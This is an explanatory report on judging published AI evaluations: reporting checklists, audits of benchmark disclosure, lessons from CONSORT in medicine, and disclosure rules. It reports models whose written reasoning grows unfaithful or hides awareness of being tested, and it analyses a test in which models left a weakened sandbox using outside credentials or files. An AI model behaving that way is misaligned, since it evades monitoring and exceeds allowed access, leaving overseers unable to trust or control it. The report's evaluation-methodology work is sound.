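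Even the full reasoning may not explain what the agent did. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 discussed a patient's self-diagnosis warily and didn't appear to rely on it, yet across many samples the self-diagnosis made the model more likely to give that diagnosis. OpenAI concluded that the written reasoning had become less faithful in this test. Models can also reason more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

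Reviewers may also disagree about what a passage means. OpenAI found that late in one model's training, its reasoning about how it might be graded became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. Low agreement on such a question belongs in the report even if a third reader settles the disagreement, because the passage is still unclear.

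A fall in how often a model says it suspects a test is also ambiguous. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware of being evaluated, or that its awareness might be harder to see. Forkast, which quotes the warning, favours the second explanation because the model reasoned about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor did at a similar level of effort. That is relevant evidence, but a model can think about how its work will be graded without believing that it is being tested.

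## Judging a published evaluation report

A reader can check a finished report against a published reporting standard. At least six such standards now exist, but only one was designed specifically for agent runs, so anyone judging an agent evaluation has to combine standards or add their own questions.

### Six standards compared

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is written for the reports developers publish with a new model. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though its creators think extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly easy.

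In January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Public comment closed on 31 March. International guidance published in July still linked to the initial draft, so readers should treat 800-2 as provisional until NIST issues a final version.

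That guidance is *Best Practice*, the document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) mentioned in earlier sections. It excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions about reliability, harness design and the set-up of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent acts. For these, it refers evaluators to NIST's draft and METR's example protocol. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so it is of limited use for judging a report's conclusions.

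*Frontier Lag* proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item candidate checklist for academic papers that test an existing language model on practical tasks, for instance in medicine or law. The paper argues that medical guidelines such as CONSORT-AI don't apply to the most common tests of this kind, which involve neither a randomised trial nor a clinical prediction model. VERSIO-AI focuses on the model version and elicitation.

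Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) set out the standard for agent runs in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had found two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points, and after an afternoon of reading they still couldn't tell which to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

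| Standard | Written by | Scope | How it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)*, version 1 (2025) | Eight researchers, most from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford | Chemical and biological benchmarks in developers' reports | Built on an earlier checklist, with comments from 23 experts; five people tried a late draft on two reports |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, 2026) | CAISI, part of NIST | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | CAISI's experience of testing models with US companies, then public comment |
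| NAAIMES guidance (2026) | Network of nine countries and the EU | Automated tests of language models, mainly of capability | Members' own work and NIST's draft |
| Evaluation Cards (2026) | Reuel and colleagues | Published results of any AI evaluation | Review of 52 papers, then interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff |
| VERSIO-AI 1.2 (2026) | Gringras and Salahshoor, in *Frontier Lag* | Academic tests of named language models | Drawn from the settings their audit examined; open for comment for 60 days |
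| Agent-run schema (2026) | Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | One evaluation of an agent | A longer list, cut down during trial scoring |

The coverage of four of these standards compares as follows:

| Topic | STREAM | Agent-run schema | Evaluation Cards | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Description, with detail for full credit | Name, version, system prompt, tools | Named for agent benchmarks | Refers agent evaluators elsewhere |
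| Environment | High-level description | Exact software image | Reproducibility check omits hardware | Refers agent evaluators elsewhere |
| Budget | Token or time limits, for full credit | Limits, tokens used, time and dollars | Token and run limits | Advice on balancing cost and sample size |
| Scoring | Nine criteria on test design and grading | Grader version, partial credit | Metric and scoring rule | Check automated grades against people's |
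| Validity checks | Quality control, refusals, alternative conditions | Failures counted by cause | Contamination, gaming and awareness, in the wider framework | Whether the test measures the intended ability; contamination |
| Registration | Whether the interpretation was registered | None | Link to a preregistration | Objectives set in advance, changes documented |

A reader judging an agent evaluation could use both the schema, which is strongest on the set-up, and STREAM, which is strongest on the link between the score and the conclusion.

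### How STREAM works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance** (three criteria) covers the capability and threat the test concerns, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Test construction and grading** (nine) covers the number and format of the questions, the making of the answer key, and the people or models that graded the answers.
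- **Elicitation** (three) covers the model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to bring out the model's full ability.
- **Performance** (three) covers the scores, their uncertainty, and the results under other conditions, such as with different tools.
- **Baselines** (five) covers how well people did on the same test. Reports should state how much time and what incentives people had, because a poorly motivated group sets the bar too low and can make the model look more dangerous than it is. Evaluators who didn't test people should explain why and offer another comparison.
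- **Interpretation** (five) covers the conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, likely improvements over the next three to six months, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements.

An evaluation normally doesn't have to meet all 28 requirements, because some are alternatives. A model-graded test with a human baseline has to meet 23, and a multiple-choice test without one has to meet 19.

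Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version worth one point:

| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling a capability in or out | Whether the score could be strong evidence either way | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether evaluators set them before the run |
| Number of questions | How many the model answered | For a shortened test, the original length and how evaluators chose the subset |
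| Model as grader | Which model | Any fine-tuning or other changes to it |
| Model version | Which versions, with which safeguards, and whether any was the released one | If none was, an estimate of how their abilities differ |
| Elicitation | A list of methods | Detailed descriptions, with token or time limits and sampling settings |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | The number of runs as well |
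| Time before release | Some statement about it | A rough figure, such as the number of days |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | What that evidence would have been | Whether the developer had registered this interpretation |

All this information must be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place.

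The last criterion in the table protects against a developer deciding what a score means after seeing it. In STREAM's model answer, a developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. Two of these are a score above the experts' average on two or more benchmarks and an improvement of at least 30 percentage points in novices' performance. Anyone with the results can then check whether the developer followed its own rule.

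Read literally, the criterion only requires the developer to state whether it registered its interpretation, so a developer that admits it didn't would also get the full point. Readers should therefore check the answer as well as the score. The invented cyber evaluation does well on both because its registered protocol covers interpretation.

In biology evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants to know how much higher the numbers would have had to be. Without that information, readers can see a score rise from one model to the next but can't tell how close it is to the level that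 would bring new precautions.

STREAM needs additions before anyone uses it for agents. It requires a description of the harness, the tools and the rule for success, but none of its 28 criteria covers reward hacking, transcript review or evaluation awareness. A report could earn every point even if the agent had copied half its answers from the internet.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied their schema to the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight were agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA and WebArena. The other four were older sets of fixed questions or programming problems. For each paper, one auditor scored five fields as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1), then averaged the fields that applied:

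| Field | Eight agent papers | Four older papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average per paper | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The auditor found that none of the eight agent papers reported inference cost or identified the exact software image. SWE-bench scored only 0.20. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, partly because it counted failures by type in each of its environments.

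The comparison on cost is less reliable than those on the other fields. MBPP, an older benchmark, received full marks for reporting the computing power used in training, while SWE-bench reported it too but scored zero because it gave no inference cost. The harness field raises the agent papers' average from 0.36 to 0.38 in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own scores, although they suggest it lowers the average. On the three fields that allow a fair comparison (benchmark, settings and failures), the agent papers average 0.48 and the older ones 0.71, so most of the gap remains.

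The audit is a pilot, and its scores depend on a single auditor's judgement calls. For two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor read only the abstract and the introductory page of the code repository, so the full papers may contain costs that the audit missed. All twelve papers introduce benchmarks, and a developer's safety report may disclose more or less than they do.

The auditor found omissions but no false statements. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that having the harness record the omitted details automatically would help more than stricter peer review. They wrote patches of about 30 lines each that add this record to two open-source harnesses. Automatic recording seems sensible for facts that software can log, such as tokens and version numbers, but it can't supply the reasons for choosing a budget or a threshold.

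### An audit of public results databases

Evaluation Cards apply a broader standard to far more results. The system combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of runs and information about models. It then flags four possible problems, without giving an overall grade: missing settings, thin documentation, results reported by only one party, and scores that may not be comparable. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can trace the figure to accuracy on the advanced part of a particular version, MATH-500.

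Reuel and colleagues used it to survey 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. (The main text of their paper gives 101,955 results.) They grouped these into about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the evaluation. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% and the sampling temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, every combination lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

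Developers reported their evaluation settings less fully than outside evaluators did. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators supplied 16.6% on average. Independent checks were also rare, since 98.2% of all model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric, and their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of them. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sample size.

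The survey measures what is in the databases, which may be less than evaluators published. The median benchmark had entries for only 10.7% of the documentation fields, or three out of 28. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database that supplies many of those fields, so the median benchmark probably had no such description. Its paper may have contained much of the missing information. When a field is missing from 100% of agent results, the import software may not collect it. The comparison between developers and outsiders is somewhat more convincing because it covers the same models and benchmarks, though the two groups' results may have reached the databases by different routes.

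### An audit of academic papers

*Frontier Lag* deals with a different fault, drawing a conclusion about "AI" from a test of one model in one configuration. Its researchers searched for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and used an automated filter to select 18,574 of the 112,303 results. They measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model of the time on an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a value of 150.

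The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers didn't state when they had tested the models, so the researchers had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index value, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that give dates may be more careful in other ways too, or the estimated dates may be too late. In either case, it is more certain that the tested models were behind than how far behind they were.

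The findings on disclosure are more useful for judging a report. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text stated when the evaluation took place. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was turned on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

*Frontier Lag* also illustrates how modest limitations in a set-up could add up. If nine features of the set-up each let the model show 95% of its ability, and their effects are independent, the result is

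0.95⁹ ≈ 63%

of what the model could do. Real effects aren't independent, since a better harness can make up for a weak prompt. The calculation still helps explain why a reader shouldn't dismiss several missing details just because each seems minor.

The papers come from medicine, law, education, coding and science, and few are likely to be safety evaluations of agents. The audit also can't show that any paper's conclusion is wrong, because nobody reran the tests with better models.

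### Judging one result: sandbox escapes by Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks. In one test, the agent worked in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5. The trade press summarised this as an improvement, as in the headline *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

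The original result is in section 6.5.1 of the system card, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz. The table below judges only the headline result, in the form most people will see. The right-hand column therefore lists questions to look up in the system card, and listing a question doesn't mean that Anthropic withheld the answer.

| Item | What the headline result discloses | What it leaves open |
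|---|---|---|
| Kind of evaluation | Propensity: what the agent does when it could leave the sandbox | Whether it could finish the task without leaving |
| Model | Mythos 5.2 and two earlier models | Which version of each |
| Safeguards | Nothing | Whether filters or monitors were on |
| Harness, prompt and tools | Nothing | Whether the prompt told the agent to stay inside |
| Environment | A deliberately weakened sandbox | How Anthropic weakened it, and how it compares with sandboxes in real use |
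| Budget | Nothing | How long the agent had to find a way out |
| Scoring | Using outside credentials or files counts | Who or what graded the runs, and whether failed attempts count |
| Sample | The share of scenarios | The number of scenarios, and of runs in each |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | The confidence intervals |
| Validity | The model voiced suspicion of tests more often than other recent Claude models | How often it did so here, and whether this changed its behaviour |
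| Registration | Nothing | What rate would have changed Anthropic's conclusion, and whether it chose that rate in advance |

The model version matters because a developer may run tests weeks before a release. METR (2026) dates its observations of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and elsewhere calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". METR was studying the model's ability to do AI research, so these details don't show which version Anthropic used in the sandbox test.

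The safeguards active during a test affect which product the result describes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections in cybersecurity and biology. If the sandbox test ran without those protections, its result may also be informative about Fable. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company tested the model's safety as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. A reader would need to confirm that the sandbox test also ran without them.

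Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, a difference too small to matter. If both models faced the same scenarios once each, the rounded percentages imply that there were at least 359. With exactly 359, the counts would be 11 for Mythos 5.2 and 12 for Opus 5.5, and the 95% interval for Mythos 5.2 would run from about 1.7% to 5.4%. With separate random samples, a difference of 0.2 percentage points would become statistically significant only at around 60,000 scenarios per model.

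The fall from 39% is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size. But the headline figures omit Mythos 5.1, the version that 5.2 replaced, so they don't show which release brought the improvement. Some of the fall could also come from newer models suspecting more often that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 did so in nearly all of UK AISI's cases, although those were different tests.

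A reader can reasonably conclude that Mythos 5.2 left this weakened sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 did. The figures are not evidence that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Opus 5.5. They also don't measure how often agents escape in ordinary use, where sandboxes may be stronger and agents may have less reason to suspect a test.

### When a complete report describes a bad evaluation

A report can meet every item on a checklist and still describe an evaluation that can't support its conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges that a report can comply even if the evaluation and the risk assessment are highly flawed, and warns against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The standard is meant to give outsiders enough information to find the flaws.

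The budget section from the first round of the invented cyber evaluation, for example, would do well on any of these standards, even though the token limit was too low for the assumed attacker. A reader would have to look at the figures, not just check that the report disclosed a budget, to see that another round was needed.

A low score on a checklist doesn't prove that the evaluation was bad. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a paper scoring 0.20 may describe careful work whose details nobody wrote down. The reader can't tell, so anyone deciding whether to release a dangerous model has good reason to ask for the details before relying on the result.

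Totals can also mislead because omissions that lose the same number of points can differ greatly in importance. Under STREAM, a developer loses one point for omitting the model version and one for omitting how long its staff had to consider the results. Readers should give most weight to omissions that could reverse the conclusion. In the second round of the cyber evaluation, for instance, the rule for counting crashes, refusals and shortcuts could determine whether the score fell above or below the threshold. The developer could not base its decision on a report that omitted this rule, even if the report met every other item.

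## How far reporting checklists improved clinical trial reports

STREAM and the other standards for AI evaluations date from 2025 and 2026, so researchers have had little time to measure whether they improve reports. Medical journals have used CONSORT since 1996. Journals that endorse it publish somewhat more complete trial reports, but in randomised tests, asking authors or reviewers to use a checklist made little difference. Reports improved more when someone checked them item by item and told the authors what was missing.

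### Making and revising the checklists

Hopewell and colleagues trace CONSORT to two 1994 initiatives that led to the first checklist in 1996. Its developers revised it in 2001 and 2010, adding a paper that explained each item in 2001. SPIRIT, a checklist for trial protocols, followed in 2013 because protocols had gaps similar to those in trial reports. The two groups merged in 2020 and began updating both checklists together. A protocol and the eventual report now describe outcomes and harms in nearly the same terms, which makes them easier to compare.

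The merged group began with a review of published comments on the old versions and a database of research on bias in trials. It used these to list possible changes for a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals anonymously over several rounds. Of the 317 people who answered the first round, 290 also answered the third. Most were statisticians or other specialists in research methods, and only 17 were patients or members of the public. In March 2023, 30 experts discussed the results for two days, and a smaller group then settled the wording.

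A Delphi survey shows which items experts consider important, but not whether authors will report them. It can also be slow. The new checklists came out in April 2025, more than five years after the work began. Liu and colleagues published CONSORT-AI much faster, 16 months after their first search for existing trials. A standard for agent evaluations would need to be written at least that quickly, because developers replace their models within months.

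| | CONSORT 2025 | SPIRIT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used for | The report of a finished trial | The protocol |
| Items | 30 | 34 |
| Changes | Seven added, three revised, one deleted | Two added, five revised, five deleted or merged |
| Main additions | Data sharing, conflicts of interest, patient involvement, how researchers assessed harms, who is in each analysis, missing data, how patients actually received the treatment | Open science section, patient involvement, more detail on harms and treatments |

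CONSORT has new items on the treatment patients actually received and on missing data. The equivalents in an agent evaluation are confirming that the reasoning setting reached the model and stating the rule for handling lost runs.

The explanatory papers give the reason for each item and examples of good reporting, but authors may never read them. *Impact of an online writing aid tool* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) criticizes the explanatory papers for running to more than 30 pages and making the important information hard to find. *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* (Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 168 leading journals' instructions to authors in 2014 and found none that referred to CONSORT's explanatory papers. The 2025 versions come with an expanded checklist that condenses each explanation into bullet points.

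### Journals that endorse CONSORT

The largest body of evidence comes from a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises the review's results from 50 evaluations, which covered 16,604 trials. The main comparison, between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that didn't, used 27 measures of completeness: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding, and a total score.

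Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the review's strict 1% level. The 25 are also weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be, because the measures overlap and many come from the same trials.

The largest significant difference on a single item was in allocation concealment, which means keeping the next assignment hidden from whoever enrols patients. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug might wait for a healthier one. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment adequately, with a 99% confidence interval from 25% to 161%. Shamseer and colleagues report that 45% of trials in endorsing journals did so, compared with 22% in other journals. More than half of the trials in endorsing journals therefore still left readers unable to judge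 a basic protection against bias. Endorsement made no difference to how well authors described the treatments.

These comparisons are weak evidence that CONSORT caused the improvement, because none of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse it. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have more staff, stricter statistical reviewers and better submissions. Comparing the same journal before and after endorsement avoids some of these problems, but reporting may have been improving anyway. Turner and colleagues rated the validity of many evaluations as low or unclear, and results for the same item often varied widely. Four of the five authors also led CONSORT or worked for it, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

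The comparison could also understate what a checklist can do, because journals often endorsed CONSORT without requiring authors to use it. Shamseer and colleagues found that the share of leading journals mentioning CONSORT in their instructions rose from 22% in 2003 to 63% in 2014. But of the 106 journals that mentioned it in 2014, only 44 required authors to use it, and only 38 required a completed checklist.

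The evidence for reporting guidelines other than CONSORT is even weaker. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* cites a systematic review of nine guidelines that could not establish whether journal endorsement was associated with more complete reports. CONSORT's record is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a new AI standard would achieve.

### Checklists that authors fill in themselves

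Requiring a completed checklist is stricter than recommending one, but it relies on authors to judge their own papers. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported…* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 randomly chosen papers with the checklists their authors had submitted. All came from journals that require the checklist and publish it. Six of the trials needed a special version of CONSORT, for instance because they assigned whole groups instead of individuals, and none of their authors had used it. The researchers checked six core items in the other six papers, which had the right form, and only one paper matched its form on all of them.

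In one paper, the authors ticked the item on allocation concealment. The paper explained that someone made a card for each possible order of the tests and picked one blindly for each participant, but readers couldn't tell how the researchers kept the assignment hidden. The authors may have believed that they had met the requirement, because the checklist uses "random" and "concealed" in a technical sense.

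Twelve papers are too few for a precise estimate, since one success in 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 35%. The result is still a reason not to treat a completed form as evidence. Editors and reviewers evidently missed these discrepancies, and the form may even have reassured them.

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested a similar requirement for animal research. Asking authors to submit a checklist did not demonstrably make their papers more complete. However, *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* cites evidence that, compared with other journals, reporting improved at ten Nature journals that made a checklist mandatory. This comparison has the same weakness as the evidence on endorsement, but a mandatory checklist may well work where editors take it seriously.

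### Randomised tests of enforcement

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested one of the easiest methods. For half of the trial reports submitted to seven journals, the editorial office emailed the peer reviewers ten important CONSORT items that authors often report badly, and asked them to check these items and request anything missing. A second trial did the same for protocols, using ten SPIRIT items.

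Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, worked with authors who were revising papers for 46 journals. Half received a checklist tailored to their type of trial, and the others received only a tool for drawing the flow diagram.

In two other trials, a person checked papers against a reporting guideline. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) tested this at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. A senior statistician compared papers with the relevant guideline and sent the authors a list of suggestions. Reading a paper and writing the review took a little over an hour. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) tested a check of eight core CONSORT items at *BMJ Open*. A doctoral student who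 had worked on reporting guidelines for two years wrote precise requests, and the editor sent them with the decision letter. For example, authors who had written only that their trial was "double-blind" had to specify who was blinded.

Barnes and colleagues intervened earliest, while people were still writing. In four hours, 41 students each used a real trial protocol to draft the methods section of a paper. For three of the section's six parts, chosen at random, software displayed the points to cover and an example of good reporting.

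| Trial | What it added | Measure | With | Without | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speich and colleagues | Email to reviewers of trial reports | Share of ten items reported | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Speich and colleagues | Email to reviewers of protocols | Share of ten items reported | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Hopewell and colleagues | Tailored checklist for authors | Share of key items reported | 51% | 47% | 4 points (−2 to 10) |
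| Cobo and colleagues | Statistician's review against a guideline | Gain on a five-point quality scale | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.25, adjusted (−0.05 to 0.54) |
| Blanco and colleagues | Specific requests from an expert | Items reported, out of eight | 7.01 | 5.68 | 1.43, adjusted (0.31 to 2.58) |
| Barnes and colleagues | Prompts and examples while writing | Completeness, out of ten | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.7) |

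The expert's requests raised completeness by about 18 percentage points and the writing prompts by 21, compared with 4 or less for the emails and the tailored checklist. The trials counted different items in different papers, so these figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is large.

The intervals for the emails and the tailored checklist rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Sending an email takes almost no effort, so even an improvement of two or three points might be worthwhile. The WebCONSORT trial lost much of its precision because 39% of the papers that entered it had to be excluded. Most of these weren't reports of randomised trials, which some journal staff apparently couldn't recognise. Hopewell and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have been too long, included too little explanation and come too late.

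The trial at *Medicina Clínica* is harder to interpret. Its main result wasn't statistically significant, although 43% of the papers given the extra review improved, compared with 20% of the others. Four papers in the comparison group received the extra review by mistake, which would tend to hide a real effect. The difference becomes significant when papers are grouped by the review they actually received, but this loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

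*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), an earlier trial at the same journal, tested two changes separately. Adding a statistician appeared to help, but suggesting a checklist to the usual reviewers did not. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled the checklist results of both trials and found no effect. The pooled result is misleading because the usual reviewers in the 2007 trial only received a suggestion, while in the other trial an expert did the checking.

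The *BMJ Open* result is the most encouraging one from real submissions, but it comes from 24 papers at one journal, and one student did all the checking. The journal rejected six of the papers, so the researchers had to estimate their final scores. Without those six, the effect is larger, at 1.75 items. The researchers also measured only the eight items that the student had checked, so the trial can't show whether the rest of each paper improved. It is still good evidence that authors will supply missing details when an editor asks for them precisely.

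Peer reviewers may have ignored the emails because they already do a lot of unpaid work. Speich and colleagues also point out that reviewers may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. They cite another trial that gave reviewers the registered primary outcome of the study they were judging. Reviewers could have used it to catch outcome switching, but the published outcomes matched the registry no better.

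The best-supported approach for an agent evaluation is to have someone outside the team check the report against a short list of essential items and send specific requests before publication. The *BMJ Open* check took 87 minutes per paper, or about 11 minutes per item. At that pace, checking all 28 STREAM criteria would take about five hours, compared with the one to two weeks METR usually spends on an evaluation. The checker need not be senior. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using a CONSORT-based tool spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. However, an AI developer can ignore the requests and publish the report itself, without having to satisfy an editor as medical authors do.

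### The AI extensions

Experts developed CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI through a similar process of surveys and meetings, and each item needed support from at least 80% of those at the final meeting. The item on handling poor-quality input data first got 77%, then passed with 97% after the group reworded it. Under CONSORT-AI, trial reports should cover the algorithm's version and errors, how the AI fits into patients' care, what skills its users need, how its output affects decisions and whether others can access the AI. Under SPIRIT-AI, trial protocols should also describe any existing evidence about the AI, as Cruz Rivera and colleagues explain.

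Later trials met most reporting requirements on average but often missed some of the most important ones. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the combined CONSORT and CONSORT-AI requirements. Every trial stated what the AI's output was, but only 20% met the requirement to state the algorithm's version, and 42% met the requirement on access to the AI or its code. These figures count items that didn't apply as met, so they may overstate compliance.

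A trial could therefore score 90% without identifying the software it had tested. The WebCONSORT trial, which deliberately counted the items that authors report worst, found much lower compliance, at 47% to 51%. Anyone who quotes a compliance rate for an AI standard should list the items it counts.

Martindale and colleagues can't show how much of the compliance is due to CONSORT-AI. Only ten trials reported using it. Their median compliance was 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 trials that mentioned no guideline, but careful authors may be more likely to use a guideline. The review didn't include trials from before CONSORT-AI for comparison, and compliance did not rise significantly with publication date. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, only two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

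### Better reports of the same research

The enforcement trials measured what papers contained, not how well researchers had done the work, and Cobo and colleagues state this limit for their own scale. A trial in which doctors could see the next patient's treatment assignment may still be biased even if its report describes the procedure in full. But the description lets readers discount the result, and people who combine several trials can give it less weight.

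A checklist is more likely to improve the research if people use it before the study starts. Chan and colleagues blame incomplete protocols for inconsistent or poor conduct of trials and for changes that better planning could have avoided. Filling the gaps would plausibly help, since someone writing a protocol can still change the design. But the SPIRIT trial by Speich and colleagues measured only the text of protocols, and the emails didn't improve it.

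By the time a paper reaches a journal, some information may no longer exist. Cobo and colleagues found that authors followed suggestions from the usual reviewers more closely than suggestions based on guidelines, and concluded that authors need to know the requirements at the start of a study. Similarly, evaluators who never logged how many tokens each run used can't report it afterwards, though they can often repeat the runs if they still have access to the same model.

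## Who can require disclosure, and what may be withheld

AI developers can publish a safety report without an editor's approval, so someone else would have to require a complete one. Evaluators, funders, customers and governments could each do so to some extent. Any rule they set has to let evaluators withhold some details, because a full description of a test for biological weapons risk could help someone make such a weapon.

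### Counterparts to journals, funders and regulators

The medical editors' registration rule worked because leading journals adopted it together, which left few good places to publish an unregistered trial. Outside evaluators could try the same by agreeing on minimum terms and refusing anything worse. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, cites early adoption of one such set of terms, the Forum's own AEF-1 standard. But a journal that rejects one trial has plenty of others to publish, while only a few companies can give evaluators access to the most capable models, so an evaluator that refuses poor terms may have nothing to evaluate.

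Charities and governments that pay for evaluations could make registration and publication a condition of funding. This wouldn't cover tests that developers pay for themselves. Large customers might have more influence over those tests, for instance if a government department asked for the full evaluation report before buying an agent.

Only a regulator can compel a developer that would rather publish nothing. The main texts so far are these:

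| Text | Standing | What developers disclose | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way of complying with the binding AI Act | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office; a public summary in some cases | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, took effect January 2026 | A public report with each new frontier model, including a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | None required, but the report must state how far third parties took part |
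| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 | A safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State requirement (2026) | A safety framework that covers the use of third parties | Annual independent audit of compliance |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary | Nothing | None |

The EU code goes furthest on the quality of the tests. Under its Appendix 3, tests should have internal validity (the result is correct for the test as run), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (others can get the same result with the same materials). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites another section of the appendix, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Developers can skip this step if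 their model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Most of the detail goes to the AI Office, so outside readers may never see it. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that they comply with the Act.

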